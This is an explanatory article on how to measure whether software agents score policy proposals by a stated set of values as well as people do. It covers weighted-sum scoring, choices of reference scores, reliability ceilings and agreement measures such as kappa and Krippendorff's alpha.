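# Measuring how well software agents score policy proposals by a set of values, compared with people

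## Scoring policy proposals by a stated set of values

Governments, companies and associations often judge proposals against a written statement of what they care about. For example, a city council might decide that cutting emissions matters most, the cost to households somewhat less, and personal liberty least, and then ask how well a planned congestion charge fits those priorities. A scorer is any person or software that reads a proposal and a value set (the statement of what matters and, where given, how much each thing matters) and judges the proposal by that value set. Software agents can now act as scorers, and anyone who plans to rely on one needs to know whether it judges as well as people given the same texts.

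The judgement may be a score on a fixed scale, a ranking of several proposals, or a yes-or-no vote. A score carries the most information because it shows how far apart two proposals are. A ranking shows only their order, and a vote shows only whether a proposal passes some threshold. But according to *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the UK's Government Analysis Function, people who rate the strength of their preferences directly tend not to repeat their answers well, whereas their rank orders are highly repeatable.

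Most such agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The prompt is the text that a user or programmer gives the model, which for this task would include the instructions, the value set and the proposal. A persona is a description in the prompt of the person the model should answer as. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model write biographies of one hundred imaginary Americans, put each biography into a prompt with a policy proposal, and instructed the model to give its reasoning and a predicted yes or no. They used five wordings of the prompt because models can be sensitive to phrasing. This kind of persona differs from a value set because the model has to guess the person's values from the biography instead of being told them.

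### Software agents that vote

In the TED talk *A bold idea to replace politicians*, César Hidalgo proposed that every citizen have a software agent able to read and vote on every bill. In the 114th US Congress, the House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000, and no citizen could study even a fraction of them. Hidalgo called this a problem of "cognitive bandwidth" that more communication would not solve. *Augmented Democracy*, a set of questions and answers on the proposal, dates the idea to a conversation in Santiago de Chile in January 2018. In it, Hidalgo asked only for unofficial, non-binding experiments and judged the technology of the time too weak to build a competent "digital twin" of a voter.

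Language models changed that judgement for many researchers. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) argues in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* that they suit the role because they process ordinary language, combine different kinds of information and can converse with the person they represent. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) discusses the plan to give each citizen a bot and what status such bots should have. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal agents that would learn from members' past actions and vote for them in blockchain-based organisations, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a forum post by the backers of a rival scheme.

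The closest existing practice to scoring proposals by a stated set of values is in shareholder voting. Large asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard let investors in some funds choose a written voting policy, which may follow standard corporate governance, environmental and social aims, or the teachings of a faith. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms that specialise in voting advice design and administer these policies, so investors can choose values without having to work out what they imply for each proposal. Investors face hundreds of shareholder proposals a year, and few want even this much involvement. In Vanguard's pilot, 2% of eligible investors took part. The paper proposes agents that would learn each investor's preferences. It lists "voting preference fidelity", or how accurately a system captures and carries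 out what shareholders want, among the requirements for any such system.

Fidelity matters more when one agent does the work of many people. A human reviewer who reads "liberty" in an unusual way mis-scores only the proposals they review, and a colleague who reads it differently may offset some of the error. A model used by a whole parliament or fund makes the same mistake on every proposal where the word matters, for everyone who relies on it. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (July 2026), Low and Duys describe a version of this problem on Habermolt, a public platform they built where personal agents deliberate for their owners. They warn that if people never come back to correct their agents, the agents end up reflecting the firm that built the underlying model, and different people's voices converge.

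### Applying values, predicting a person, predicting a group

Most of the proposals above call for an agent that predicts votes. That is a different job from applying a value set, and discussions of voting agents often run together three questions:

- Does the agent apply a stated value set correctly?
- Does it predict what a particular person would say?
- Does it predict what a group will decide?

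An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. For example, a council member who helped write the resolution on emissions, cost and liberty might vote against the congestion charge because she drives to work. An agent that returns "yes" may have applied her stated values correctly, but it has failed to predict her vote. The Government Analysis Function's guide makes the same distinction when it classes its own methods as prescriptive, meaning that they indicate what to decide if the decision maker is consistent with preferences stated earlier. Real voters don't commit to being consistent in this way.

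Political theory makes a related distinction between delegates, who vote as their constituents would, and trustees, who vote as they think best for their constituents. Fulay and colleagues point out that most research on models as representatives treats them as delegates, since it checks their answers against people's expressed preferences. A scorer with a stated value set has to apply that text regardless of how the owner usually votes or what the model might predict would serve the owner's long-term interests, so it is neither a delegate nor a trustee.

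Applying a set of values and predicting a person's ratings can overlap. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes a method that condenses examples of a person's ratings into a plain-language description of their values, which a model then uses to estimate how they would rate other items. The model applies stated values, as a scoring agent would, but its estimates are checked against the person's own ratings. If an estimate is wrong, either the model misapplied the description or the description left something out, and the error alone does not show which. The descriptions preserved more than 70% of the useful information in the examples, so some errors may come from what they left out.

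Predicting a group's vote is easier in one way than predicting each person's, because individual errors can cancel. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a proposal, and an agent wrongly counts 20 supporters as opponents and 20 opponents as supporters. Its forecast of 60 votes is exactly right, although it misjudged 40 people. For this reason, Gudiño-Rosero tests predictions of individual choices separately from predictions of a population's aggregate preferences. Group decisions also depend on the rule for combining preferences. In *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026) describe a choice between putting several polluting power plants in one neighbourhood and spreading them across many. A simple majority vote puts them all in one neighbourhood, but a rule that gives more say to the people worst affected might spread them out. An agent could forecast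 either outcome correctly without applying anyone's value set.

The research literature divides the field differently, which makes its results easy to misread. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines *steerable* models as those that faithfully reflect a given attribute or perspective, which may be a value, a school of thought or a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts adaptation to a single user as steering, and contrasts steering with *distributional* pluralism, where the spread of a model's answers should roughly match the spread in a population. One survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), lists a single system under both headings because the system's evaluation covered both steering towards demographic groups and the match to national survey answers. A good result on "steerability" may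 therefore concern a stated value, one user or a demographic group, and readers can tell which only by checking what the researchers compared the model's answers with.

### A worked example

Return to the council and give its values weights: 0.5 for emissions, 0.3 for household cost and 0.2 for personal liberty. A scorer rates each proposal from 0 to 10 on each criterion, where a higher number is always better, so that a low rating on household cost means an expensive proposal. The overall score is the weighted sum

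S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃,

where the weights w add up to 1 and the r are the ratings. This is the standard formula of multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options that serve several objectives at once. Ann rates the congestion charge 8 on emissions, 3 on household cost and 6 on liberty, and her score is 4.0 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 6.1. Ben thinks that it will cut emissions a little less and cost households a little less. Carla shares Ben's ratings but has swapped the weights on emissions and cost.

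| Scorer | Emissions | Household cost | Liberty | Weights used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 3 | 6 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.1 |
| Ben | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 5.9 |
| Carla | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 5.3 |

Ann and Ben both apply the council's values as written but disagree about what the charge would do, so better evidence on traffic and prices could bring them to agree. Ben and Carla agree about what the charge would do but score it differently because Carla has departed from the value set. Rereading the resolution will resolve that difference, whereas more evidence about traffic will not. Hofweber and colleagues make the same distinction for regulations, which may need revision because the facts have changed (a pollutant turns out to be more harmful than regulators thought) or because society's values have.

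The size of the gap between two scores is a poor guide to its cause. If the council approves anything that scores 6 or more, Ann votes yes at 6.1 and Ben votes no at 5.9, although they are equally faithful to the values. A fourth scorer with ratings of 7, 4 and 7 and the correct weights would match Ann's 6.1 despite disagreeing with her on every criterion. The 0.8-point gap between Ann and Carla also has no single split between effects (the ratings) and values (the weights), because the split depends on which is changed first. If the ratings are changed first, they account for 0.2 points and the weights for 0.6. If the weights are changed first, they lower the score by 1.0 and the ratings then raise it by 0.2. Holding the ratings fixed gives a clean test of whether a scorer follows the weights.

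A rating such as Ann's 8 for emissions combines a forecast of the tonnes saved with a judgement of how good that saving is. The guide separates the two where possible. Scorers first estimate performance from evidence or expert judgement, then convert it into points using a curve agreed with the decision makers. In the guide's example of an emergency service, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points out of 100, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The guide describes writing down a rating directly as less rigorous.

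A value set also needs to state the range of outcomes each weight covers, because the weight's meaning depends on that range. People tend to give a criterion such as safety a heavy weight because it sounds important, even when the best and worst options hardly differ on it. Swing weighting addresses this by having people weigh the whole move from worst to best on each criterion, and the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* treats it as the critical element of the method. Suppose household cost has a weight of 0.3 and emissions a weight of 0.5. If household cost ranges from nothing to £20 a year, £20 counts for three fifths as much as the entire range in emissions. If it ranges up to £2,000, the same weights place far less value on each pound.

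### Value sets in prose

Few organisations state their values as numerical weights. The council's resolution is more likely to read: "Cutting emissions matters most, but policy should not burden ordinary households and should respect people's freedom to choose." With this wording, Ann's ratings of 8, 3 and 6 no longer lead to one score. The sentence fits any weights that put emissions above each of the other two criteria, and these give scores from just over 5.5 up to 8. Two scorers could agree on every effect of the charge and still differ by more than two points without either misreading the text. A third could treat "should not burden ordinary households" as a veto and reject the charge for its 3 on cost, however much carbon it saves. The weighted sum allows no vetoes unless someone sets minimum levels beforehand, because a high rating on one criterion can make up for a low rating on another.

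Values stated in prose can also be conditional. For example, freedom of choice might matter a good deal when the poor are the ones harmed by losing it, and rather little otherwise. A weighted sum, however, is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. The guide treats the answer "it depends" as a warning that this assumption may not hold, and recommends reworking the criteria.

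Even the criteria can be open to interpretation. *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making* (Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues) considers what "social justice" could mean for a city's water supply. It divides the value into redistribution of wealth and equal opportunities, and gives each measurable indicators, including the share of household income spent on utilities and the share of households using less than 100 litres per person a day. A subsidy for poor households might improve the first indicator and barely change the second. If the value set doesn't specify indicators, each scorer has to choose them independently. It is therefore harder to decide what to compare an agent's scores with when the values are stated in prose than when they are given as explicit weights.

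In *Managing Values in Science*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg (2024) doubts that anyone can convey their values in writing. Knowing that a person values the environment is of little use to someone deciding on their behalf, who needs to know how much of everything else the person would give up for it. Winsberg holds that these comparisons are too many and too complex to write down and pass on. Beliefs and values are also entangled in every decision, and neither an observer nor the decision maker can fully separate them afterwards.

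Winsberg objects to the advice that scientists should take their values from the public, because much of a scientist's work consists of small technical choices that no list of values could foresee. The objection is weaker for a council scoring proposals on three criteria, because its job is narrower and its weights, given with ranges, supply the kind of comparison that Winsberg finds missing. The objection applies fully when scorers only vote yes or no under a set of values described in prose. A scorer may vote "no" to the congestion charge because they expect it to cut few emissions, or because they care more about household bills than the council does, and the vote doesn't show which. Asking every scorer, human or agent, to rate each criterion as well as give a verdict separates these reasons only partly, because a rating also reflects both forecast and preference.

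## What the agent's scores should be compared with

Judging whether an agent scored the congestion charge wrongly requires a reference score, which is the score that counts as right. It can come from whoever wrote the value set, trained experts, a panel (several lay people who score the same proposals under the same value set), people who hold the values, or a formula. Each source has its own kind of error, so the choice of reference determines what a good result would show.

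### Five sources of reference scores

The council that wrote the resolution knows best what it meant by "ordinary households", so its scores are a suitable standard for testing the claim that an agent applies the values as their author intended. But authors sometimes judge badly, and they may be swayed by considerations that aren't in the text, such as a dislike of the firm that would run the charge. A committee may have no single intention, because its members may have agreed on the wording while reading it differently. Any one person's scores are also a noisy standard. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a study by LaDuca, Engel and Chovan in which thirteen physicians judged the severity of heart failure from thirty patient profiles. Their judgements correlated at 0.62 with those of the single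 physician who served as the standard. (A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact step, and 0 when they have no linear relation.) The correlation alone doesn't show whether the thirteen physicians or the one used as the standard misjudged.

Trained experts tend to score more consistently than novices. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled five decades of experiments in which people judged cases from several pieces of information. After allowing for differences between the tasks, it found that experts were more consistent but no better at giving each piece of information its proper weight. Training can also spread habits that aren't part of the value set. If every transport economist on a panel ignores small losses of liberty, averaging their scores will not correct the omission. Agreement with expert scores supports the claim that an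 agent matches professional practice, which may or may not be what the council wants.

A lay panel is the better reference for testing whether an agent interprets a set of values as the public would. Its members make more careless mistakes and know less about what a policy would do, and their own politics can affect their scores. Even careful members will disagree. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people rated social media posts for a fixed list of values, and their agreement was low. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities thought it strongly expressed concern for equality, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

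People who hold the values may understand them best. For example, practising members of a faith probably know better than outsiders what their tradition means by "stewardship", which matters to a fund that votes by that faith's teachings. But their own opinions of a proposal also reflect party loyalty and personal interest, so comparing the agent's scores with those opinions can only show how well it predicts what such people think. To show how well the agent applies the value set, its scores should be compared with scores that these people give based only on the text of the value set.

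If the value set gives weights, a formula can produce the reference scores. The weighted sum from the council example applies the weights the same way every time, so any error comes from the ratings or from the assumption that the values add up without vetoes or conditions. If people supply the ratings, their mistakes about what the charge would do affect the reference scores. If the agent supplies them, a match shows only that it did the arithmetic correctly. Agreement with a formula can therefore support the claim that an agent combines the criteria as the weights require, but not that it judges effects well. If the value set is written in prose, somebody has to interpret it to choose the weights first.

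### How high agreement with people can go

Because human scores contain error, even a faultless agent cannot match them exactly. Classical test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with error in test scores, treats each human score as a sum of two parts:

X = T + e.

A person's score can be written as T + e. T is the judgement that the panel's members share, defined as the average score that a very large number of such people would give, and e is the person's error on that occasion. If the errors are uncorrelated with one another and with T, two people's scores are correlated only because they share T. That correlation equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from T, which is the reliability of one person's score. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) uses this to derive a ceiling on a scorer's correlation with human scores. The ceiling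 is the square root of the reliability, and a scorer would reach it by reproducing T exactly.

Suppose two panel members' scores correlate at 0.49. An agent that captured their shared judgement perfectly would correlate with either of them at √0.49, or 0.70. The correlation would fall short of 1 only because of error in the person's scores.

The mean of several people's scores makes a better reference because their errors partly cancel. In the example, T accounts for 0.49 of the variance in one person's scores and error for 0.51. Averaging five people leaves the first part alone and divides the second by five, to about 0.10, so the reliability rises to 0.49/0.59, or 0.83. The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula, which *SCRIBE* (2026) uses to work out reliability for other numbers of raters:

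ρₙ = nρ₁ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ₁),

where ρ₁ is the reliability of one person's score and ρₙ that of the mean of n people. The ceiling against the mean of five is √0.83, or about 0.91.

| People averaged in the reference | Reliability of their mean | Correlation of a perfect agent | Correlation of an agent with as much error as one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
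| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

The last column uses a second formula from Uto, √(ρ₁ρₙ), for an agent meant to replace one human scorer. The ceiling is also lower for an agent whose scores vary from run to run. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates this ceiling as the square root of the product of the human reliability and the model's own. If two runs of an agent correlate at 0.90, its ceiling against the mean of five human scorers falls from 0.91 to 0.86. Averaging several runs would bring it most of the way back to 0.91.

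These formulas assume that people's errors are independent. As Uto points out, when raters share a bias, their average contains more error than the formulas allow for, so the true ceiling may be lower than the calculated one. The transport economists' neglect of liberty is part of T itself, so giving liberty its proper weight would keep an agent below the ceiling.

In real panels, some proposals also attract more scorers than others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling from the spread of the individual ratings on each item, which allows for different numbers of raters and different amounts of disagreement. On a set of film ratings where some films had five raters and others had hundreds, this estimate was 0.72, close to the correlation of 0.73 between two halves of the raters. A standard reliability coefficient for the same ratings was 0.90. Cumlin recommends using the method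 with at least 50 items with three ratings each.

Ceilings can differ between kinds of item within one dataset. Cumlin tested a program that rates the quality of recorded speech and found a correlation of 0.87 overall, against a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39, but the ceiling was only 0.70, so unreliable human ratings accounted for part of the drop. A council might find that its panel agrees closely about transport proposals and hardly at all about policing. A single overall ceiling would then be too high for policing and too low for transport. In a small test, an agent may score above the ceiling by chance, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes.

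### Agreeing with people more than they agree with one another

In the example, two people's scores correlate at 0.49, while an agent with exactly as much error as either of them correlates at 0.64 with the mean of five people's scores. The agent's correlation is higher only because the mean is less noisy than one person's scores. Comparing the two numbers directly would therefore make the agent seem to outperform people, although it judges no better than they do.

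This comparison is common in research on automatic essay marking. In one set of student essays that Uto analysed, pairs of human markers agreed at 0.754 on average. A program with as much error as one marker would reach 0.805 when compared with the markers' average, and a perfect program would reach 0.926. (The figures are weighted kappas, which behave much like correlations here.) In a second set, with noisier marks, the three figures were 0.501, 0.577 and 0.816. Agreement between human markers is therefore too easy a target for a program that is compared with an average, and it falls further below the best possible score as the markers get noisier.

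Large panels make the gap wider still. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used recordings of English learners that about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. Two raters correlated at 0.39 on average, and a typical rater correlated with the consensus at 0.62, which is the "single-human ceiling" of the title. Uehara's program correlated with the consensus at 0.82, more than twice the correlation between two raters but only about 83% of the maximum possible 0.99. The program also agreed with the consensus better than 81% of the individual raters did, which is the most informative result because it compares people and the program against the same standard.

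In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on a task close to scoring proposals by a set of values. They had OpenAI's o3 language model score chatbots' replies on how well the replies supported the user's capacity to shape their own future. The model started each reply at ten points and deducted points according to a written rubric. Then 468 paid online workers scored 900 of the replies using nearly the same materials, with about five workers scoring each reply. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.583 between the model and the workers' mean score, and 0.320 between each worker and the mean of the other workers.

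Both figures are measured against a mean, so averaging explains little of this gap. If alpha behaved exactly like a correlation, an agent with as much error as one worker would have reached about 0.34. The model came closer to the crowd's average than a typical worker did, and Sturgeon and colleagues take this as support for using models rather than crowdworkers as judges.

The model may have outperformed the workers because it scored more consistently, rather than because it understood the rubric better. Each worker scored only about ten replies, and a harsh worker and a lenient one will give different scores even if they notice the same faults. The model applied one standard of severity to all 900 replies. It could have misread part of the rubric the same way every time and still have outperformed workers who were hurried or tired. On the same rough arithmetic, a perfect match with the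 workers' shared judgement would have produced about 0.75, which leaves plenty of room for systematic misreading.

Errors of this sort show up most clearly where people agree. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used sentence pairs that five people had labelled by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the human majority and Claude 3 Sonnet, so the model looked slightly better than an average annotator. But on the 58% of pairs where all five people gave the same answer, the model disagreed with them about 11% of the time. Errors are much harder to see on items that divide people, because when two people already disagree with each other, even a random third answer can do no worse than disagree with both. An evaluator of policy scores can look for the same pattern by reporting agreement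 separately for proposals on which the panel was nearly unanimous.

### Dividing by a person's own consistency

When the reference is a single person, such as the author of the value set, there are no other people whose errors could cancel theirs. A common remedy is to have the person score the same items again some weeks later and to divide:

normalised accuracy = (agreement between agent and person) / (agreement between the person's first and second answers).

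In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built agents from interviews and surveys of 1,052 Americans and tested how well each agent predicted its person's answers to other survey questions. Among agents with no training on other people's answers to those questions, the best matched 72.8% of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.92. Always choosing the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.75, without using any information about the individual. The agents covered 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points between that baseline and the retest, or about two thirds.

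The ratio can also exceed 1. Imagine a person with a settled opinion on each of many yes-no questions who gives the settled answer 90% of the time and slips at random otherwise. Two rounds of answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agent that always gives the settled answer will match either round 90% of the time, and its normalised accuracy will be 1.10. With correlations, the remedy is to divide by the square root of the retest correlation, since that is the ceiling. If the agent varies between runs too, Spearman's correction for attenuation takes account of both sides:

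corrected r = r / √(reliability of person × reliability of agent).

On questions with ordered answers, this correction raised the correlation between Park and colleagues' agents and their participants from 0.64 to 0.74.

Both versions overrate an agent when the person answers inconsistently, because a small denominator turns modest agreement into a high ratio. They also count every changed answer as error, although a council member may have learned something about congestion charges in the meantime. Rerunning a model captures only the randomness in how it picks its answers, while people's answers also change with the occasion and over time. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) therefore avoids the term "test-retest reliability" for its simulated respondents. Switching off the randomness in an agent's answers makes its reruns agree perfectly, but brings its scores no closer to the value set.

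### Locating a disagreement with the lens model

A low correlation between an agent and its reference doesn't show whether the agent weighs the values differently or weighs them correctly but inconsistently. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model offers a way to tell. It describes a judgement and the thing judged as separate functions of the same cues, the pieces of information available to the judge. In one study in this tradition, physicians judged the severity of a cancer from biopsy slides, and the researcher compared their judgements with how long the patients lived. For policy scores, the cues would be a proposal's ratings on emissions, household cost and liberty, and the agent's scores and the reference scores would each be a function of those ratings.

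The evaluator first needs one set of criterion ratings for every proposal. A regression then finds, for each scorer, the weighted sum of those ratings that best reproduces the scorer's overall scores. The correlation r between the two sets of scores breaks down as

r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²).

R₁ is the correlation between the agent's actual scores and those its weighted sum predicts, so it measures how closely the agent keeps to fixed weights. R₂ is the same quantity for the reference. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums and would be 1 if both scorers used the same weights. C is the correlation between the parts of the agent's and the reference's scores that their weighted sums don't predict.

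Suppose that r is 0.60, R₂ is 0.90 and C is zero. If R₁ is 0.95, G must be about 0.70. The agent applies its weights consistently, but they differ from the reference's, so a clearer statement of the weights might help. If R₁ is only 0.67, G must be close to 1. The agent's weights then match the reference's on average, but it applies them inconsistently, and averaging several runs is the easier fix.

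G also depends on which proposals are in the test. In the earlier example, Carla swapped the council's weights on emissions and cost. If ratings on the three criteria vary equally and independently across proposals, the G between her weights and the council's is 0.89, high enough that the mistake could go unnoticed. If proposals that cut emissions also tend to cost households more, with a correlation of −0.5 between those two ratings, G drops to 0.74.

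A consistent scorer can still have a low R. A scorer who rejects every proposal with a cost rating below 4 follows a strict rule that no weighted sum can reproduce. A scorer who disagrees with the common ratings, because they expect the charge to cut less traffic, will also seem to stray from fixed weights. Having the scorer repeat the task helps identify real inconsistency, since only an erratic scorer's answers will change much. If the agent and the people apply the same veto, the parts of their scores that the weights don't explain will correlate, and C will rise above zero.

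### Replacing a judge with an equation

The regression equation fitted to a person's judgements can be used in place of the person, which psychologists call judgemental bootstrapping. In Karelaia and Hogarth's review of 259 task settings, people's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the true outcome, while linear models of the same people averaged 0.64. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 settings from 86 papers.) The equation can outperform the person because it keeps the person's weights but applies them consistently, which raises R from an average of 0.80 to 1. It leaves out anything the person knew that a weighted sum can't express, but this was usually little, since C averaged only 0.05. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that a proper test would use cases that weren't used to fit the equation.

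A later review, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), found a smaller advantage. It left out experiments that gave people feedback or a chance to learn. The equation was more accurate in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, but the average gain in correlation was 0.07, with a gain of 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. Correcting a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar flaws raised the estimated gain to 0.23.

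Most of these tasks had an outcome that no one's opinion could change, such as a share price or the next day's temperature. Only four of Kaufmann and Wittmann's 52 tasks used someone's judgement as the standard, which is the closest to scoring proposals by values. The gain in those four was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded experiments on conflict resolution in which one person tried to match another's judgements. So the finding that an equation does better than the judge it models is well supported for forecasts but has barely been tested for judgements of value.

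### Whether people are the right standard

Some of this evidence suggests that people are the wrong standard for an agent. They apply their own weights inconsistently, and they do worse when there are more criteria. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, average G was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more. The members of a council with eight priorities may be unable to follow their own resolution as faithfully as software can. If so, marking an agent down for departing from their scores would penalise it for following the resolution more closely.

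This argument succeeds when a value set has explicit weights and agreed ratings. The formula then determines what the score should be, and people's failure to compute it in their heads is no reason to prefer their answers. People still have to judge what the ratings and weights should be.

When values are written in prose, people's scores can't be checked against a formula. "Should not burden ordinary households" means whatever its author and readers take it to mean, and an agent that consistently applied some other meaning would be wrong every time. Consistency is easy for a model to achieve. In Elangovan and colleagues' experiment, repeated answers from Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for agreement with the human majority. Bootstrapping research can't show that an agent scores better than people either, because researchers could check those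 equations against share prices and temperatures, and there is no such check on how well a congestion charge fits a value written as a sentence.

Epstein and colleagues go further and doubt that there is one right answer for people to approximate. They argue that disagreement over which values a text expresses is often meaningful and that averaging hides it, a view they call perspectivism. They instead train models to predict each person's reading. Averaging can mislead. If half a panel treats the sentence about households as a veto and scores the charge 1, while the other half treats it as one consideration among several and scores it 7, the mean of 4 matches nobody's reading. But a council needs one score per proposal and cannot adopt a separate reading for each resident. It would do better to treat such a split as evidence that the resolution is incomplete, which it can fix by saying whether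 it meant the sentence as a veto.

The most defensible position is that people determine what a prose value set means, but any one person's scores are weak evidence of that meaning. An agent could therefore apply a council's values better than any single member does. To show this, an evaluator could collect the proposals on which the agent and the panel differ most and ask the council to choose between the two scores without knowing which came from the agent. Sturgeon and colleagues did something like this informally. They inspected cases where the model and the workers disagreed, and tended to side with the model. Because the rubric was theirs, they were well placed to say what it meant, but they were also likely to favour a scorer that took it literally.

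## Measures of agreement and accuracy

Suppose a panel has scored ten proposals from 1 to 5 under a council's value set, and two agents have scored the same proposals.

| Proposal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

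Agent A ranks the proposals in the same order as the panel but scores each one a point too low. Agent B matches the panel's score on six proposals and is off by a point on the other four, two too high and two too low. The common measures rank the two agents differently because they penalise different errors. Error in the panel's scores limits how well any agent can do, but the calculations below treat those scores as correct.

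### Exact matches

Percentage agreement is the share of proposals to which the agent gives the panel's score, which is 0% for A and 60% for B. It treats a miss of one point like a miss of four, and it makes no allowance for matches that arise by chance. Cohen's kappa makes that allowance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if both scorers gave each score as often as they did, but independently of each other. The panel gives 30% of the proposals a 4 and A gives 20% a 4, so by chance both would give a 4 on 6% of the proposals. Matching 3s and matching 2s add 6% each, so Pₑ is 0.18 and A's kappa is (0 − 0.18)/0.82, or −0.22. For B, Pₑ is 0.26 and kappa is 0.34/0.74, or 0.46.

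A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. By this measure, A agrees with the panel less than a random scorer would, although anyone who knew about A's missing point could recover the panel's scores exactly from A's.

### Credit for near misses

Weighted kappa makes the penalty depend on the size of the miss:

κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance).

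The penalty is either the gap in points (linear weights) or the square of the gap (quadratic weights). The expected penalty is the average over all hundred pairings of one of the panel's ten scores with one of the agent's ten. With quadratic weights, it is 3.48 for agent A and 2.48 for agent B. A's observed penalty is 1 on every proposal, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.48, or 0.71. B's observed penalty averages 0.4, so its weighted kappa is 0.84. With linear weights, A gets 0.33 and B gets 0.68.

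Quadratic weights favor A because they penalize small misses lightly compared with large ones, and A makes only small misses. The choice of weights also changes kappa on real data. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators' ratings of how generally a legal issue was stated had a linear kappa of 0.40, a quadratic kappa of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.63.

Weighted kappa also mixes errors of level with errors of order. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model scored how much of a hidden equation other models had recovered, using a five-level scale. Its quadratic-weighted kappa with the majority view of five experts was 0.84, the same as B's. That figure could have come from a judge that was always slightly harsh or from one that made occasional mistakes in both directions.

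Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average distance between two scores for the same proposal, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two scores from the whole pool. The evaluator chooses how to measure distance to suit the scale. With squared distances, alpha is 0.68 for A and 0.85 for B. If any mismatch counts as a distance of 1, alpha is −0.22 for A and 0.49 for B. Alpha works with any number of scorers and with missing scores, so it suits panels whose members each scored only some of the proposals.

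For two scorers and unordered categories, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not equivalent to it, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, treats them as equivalent. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each scorer uses each category, whereas alpha pools the two scorers' ratings. When one scorer is more generous than the other, pooling makes alpha lower than kappa, apart from a small correction for sample size.

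### The size and direction of errors

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap in points, and level error is the average gap with its sign kept:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − pᵢ|  and  level error = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − pᵢ),

where aᵢ is the agent's score for proposal i and pᵢ is the panel's. A has an MAE of 1.0 and a level error of −1.0. B has an MAE of 0.4 and a level error of zero, because its two high scores cancel its two low ones. A level error of zero can therefore hide any number of mistakes, and an evaluator should never report it alone.

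MAE is in points on the scale, so a council can judge whether an error of 0.4 is tolerable. But it doesn't show whether the agent can distinguish good proposals from bad ones. An agent that gave all ten proposals a 3 would have an MAE of 1.0, the same as A's, but a weighted kappa of 0, because its scores would contain no information.

Squaring the gaps makes it possible to separate the kinds of error:

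mean squared error = (level error)² + (sₐ − sₚ)² + 2sₐsₚ(1 − r).

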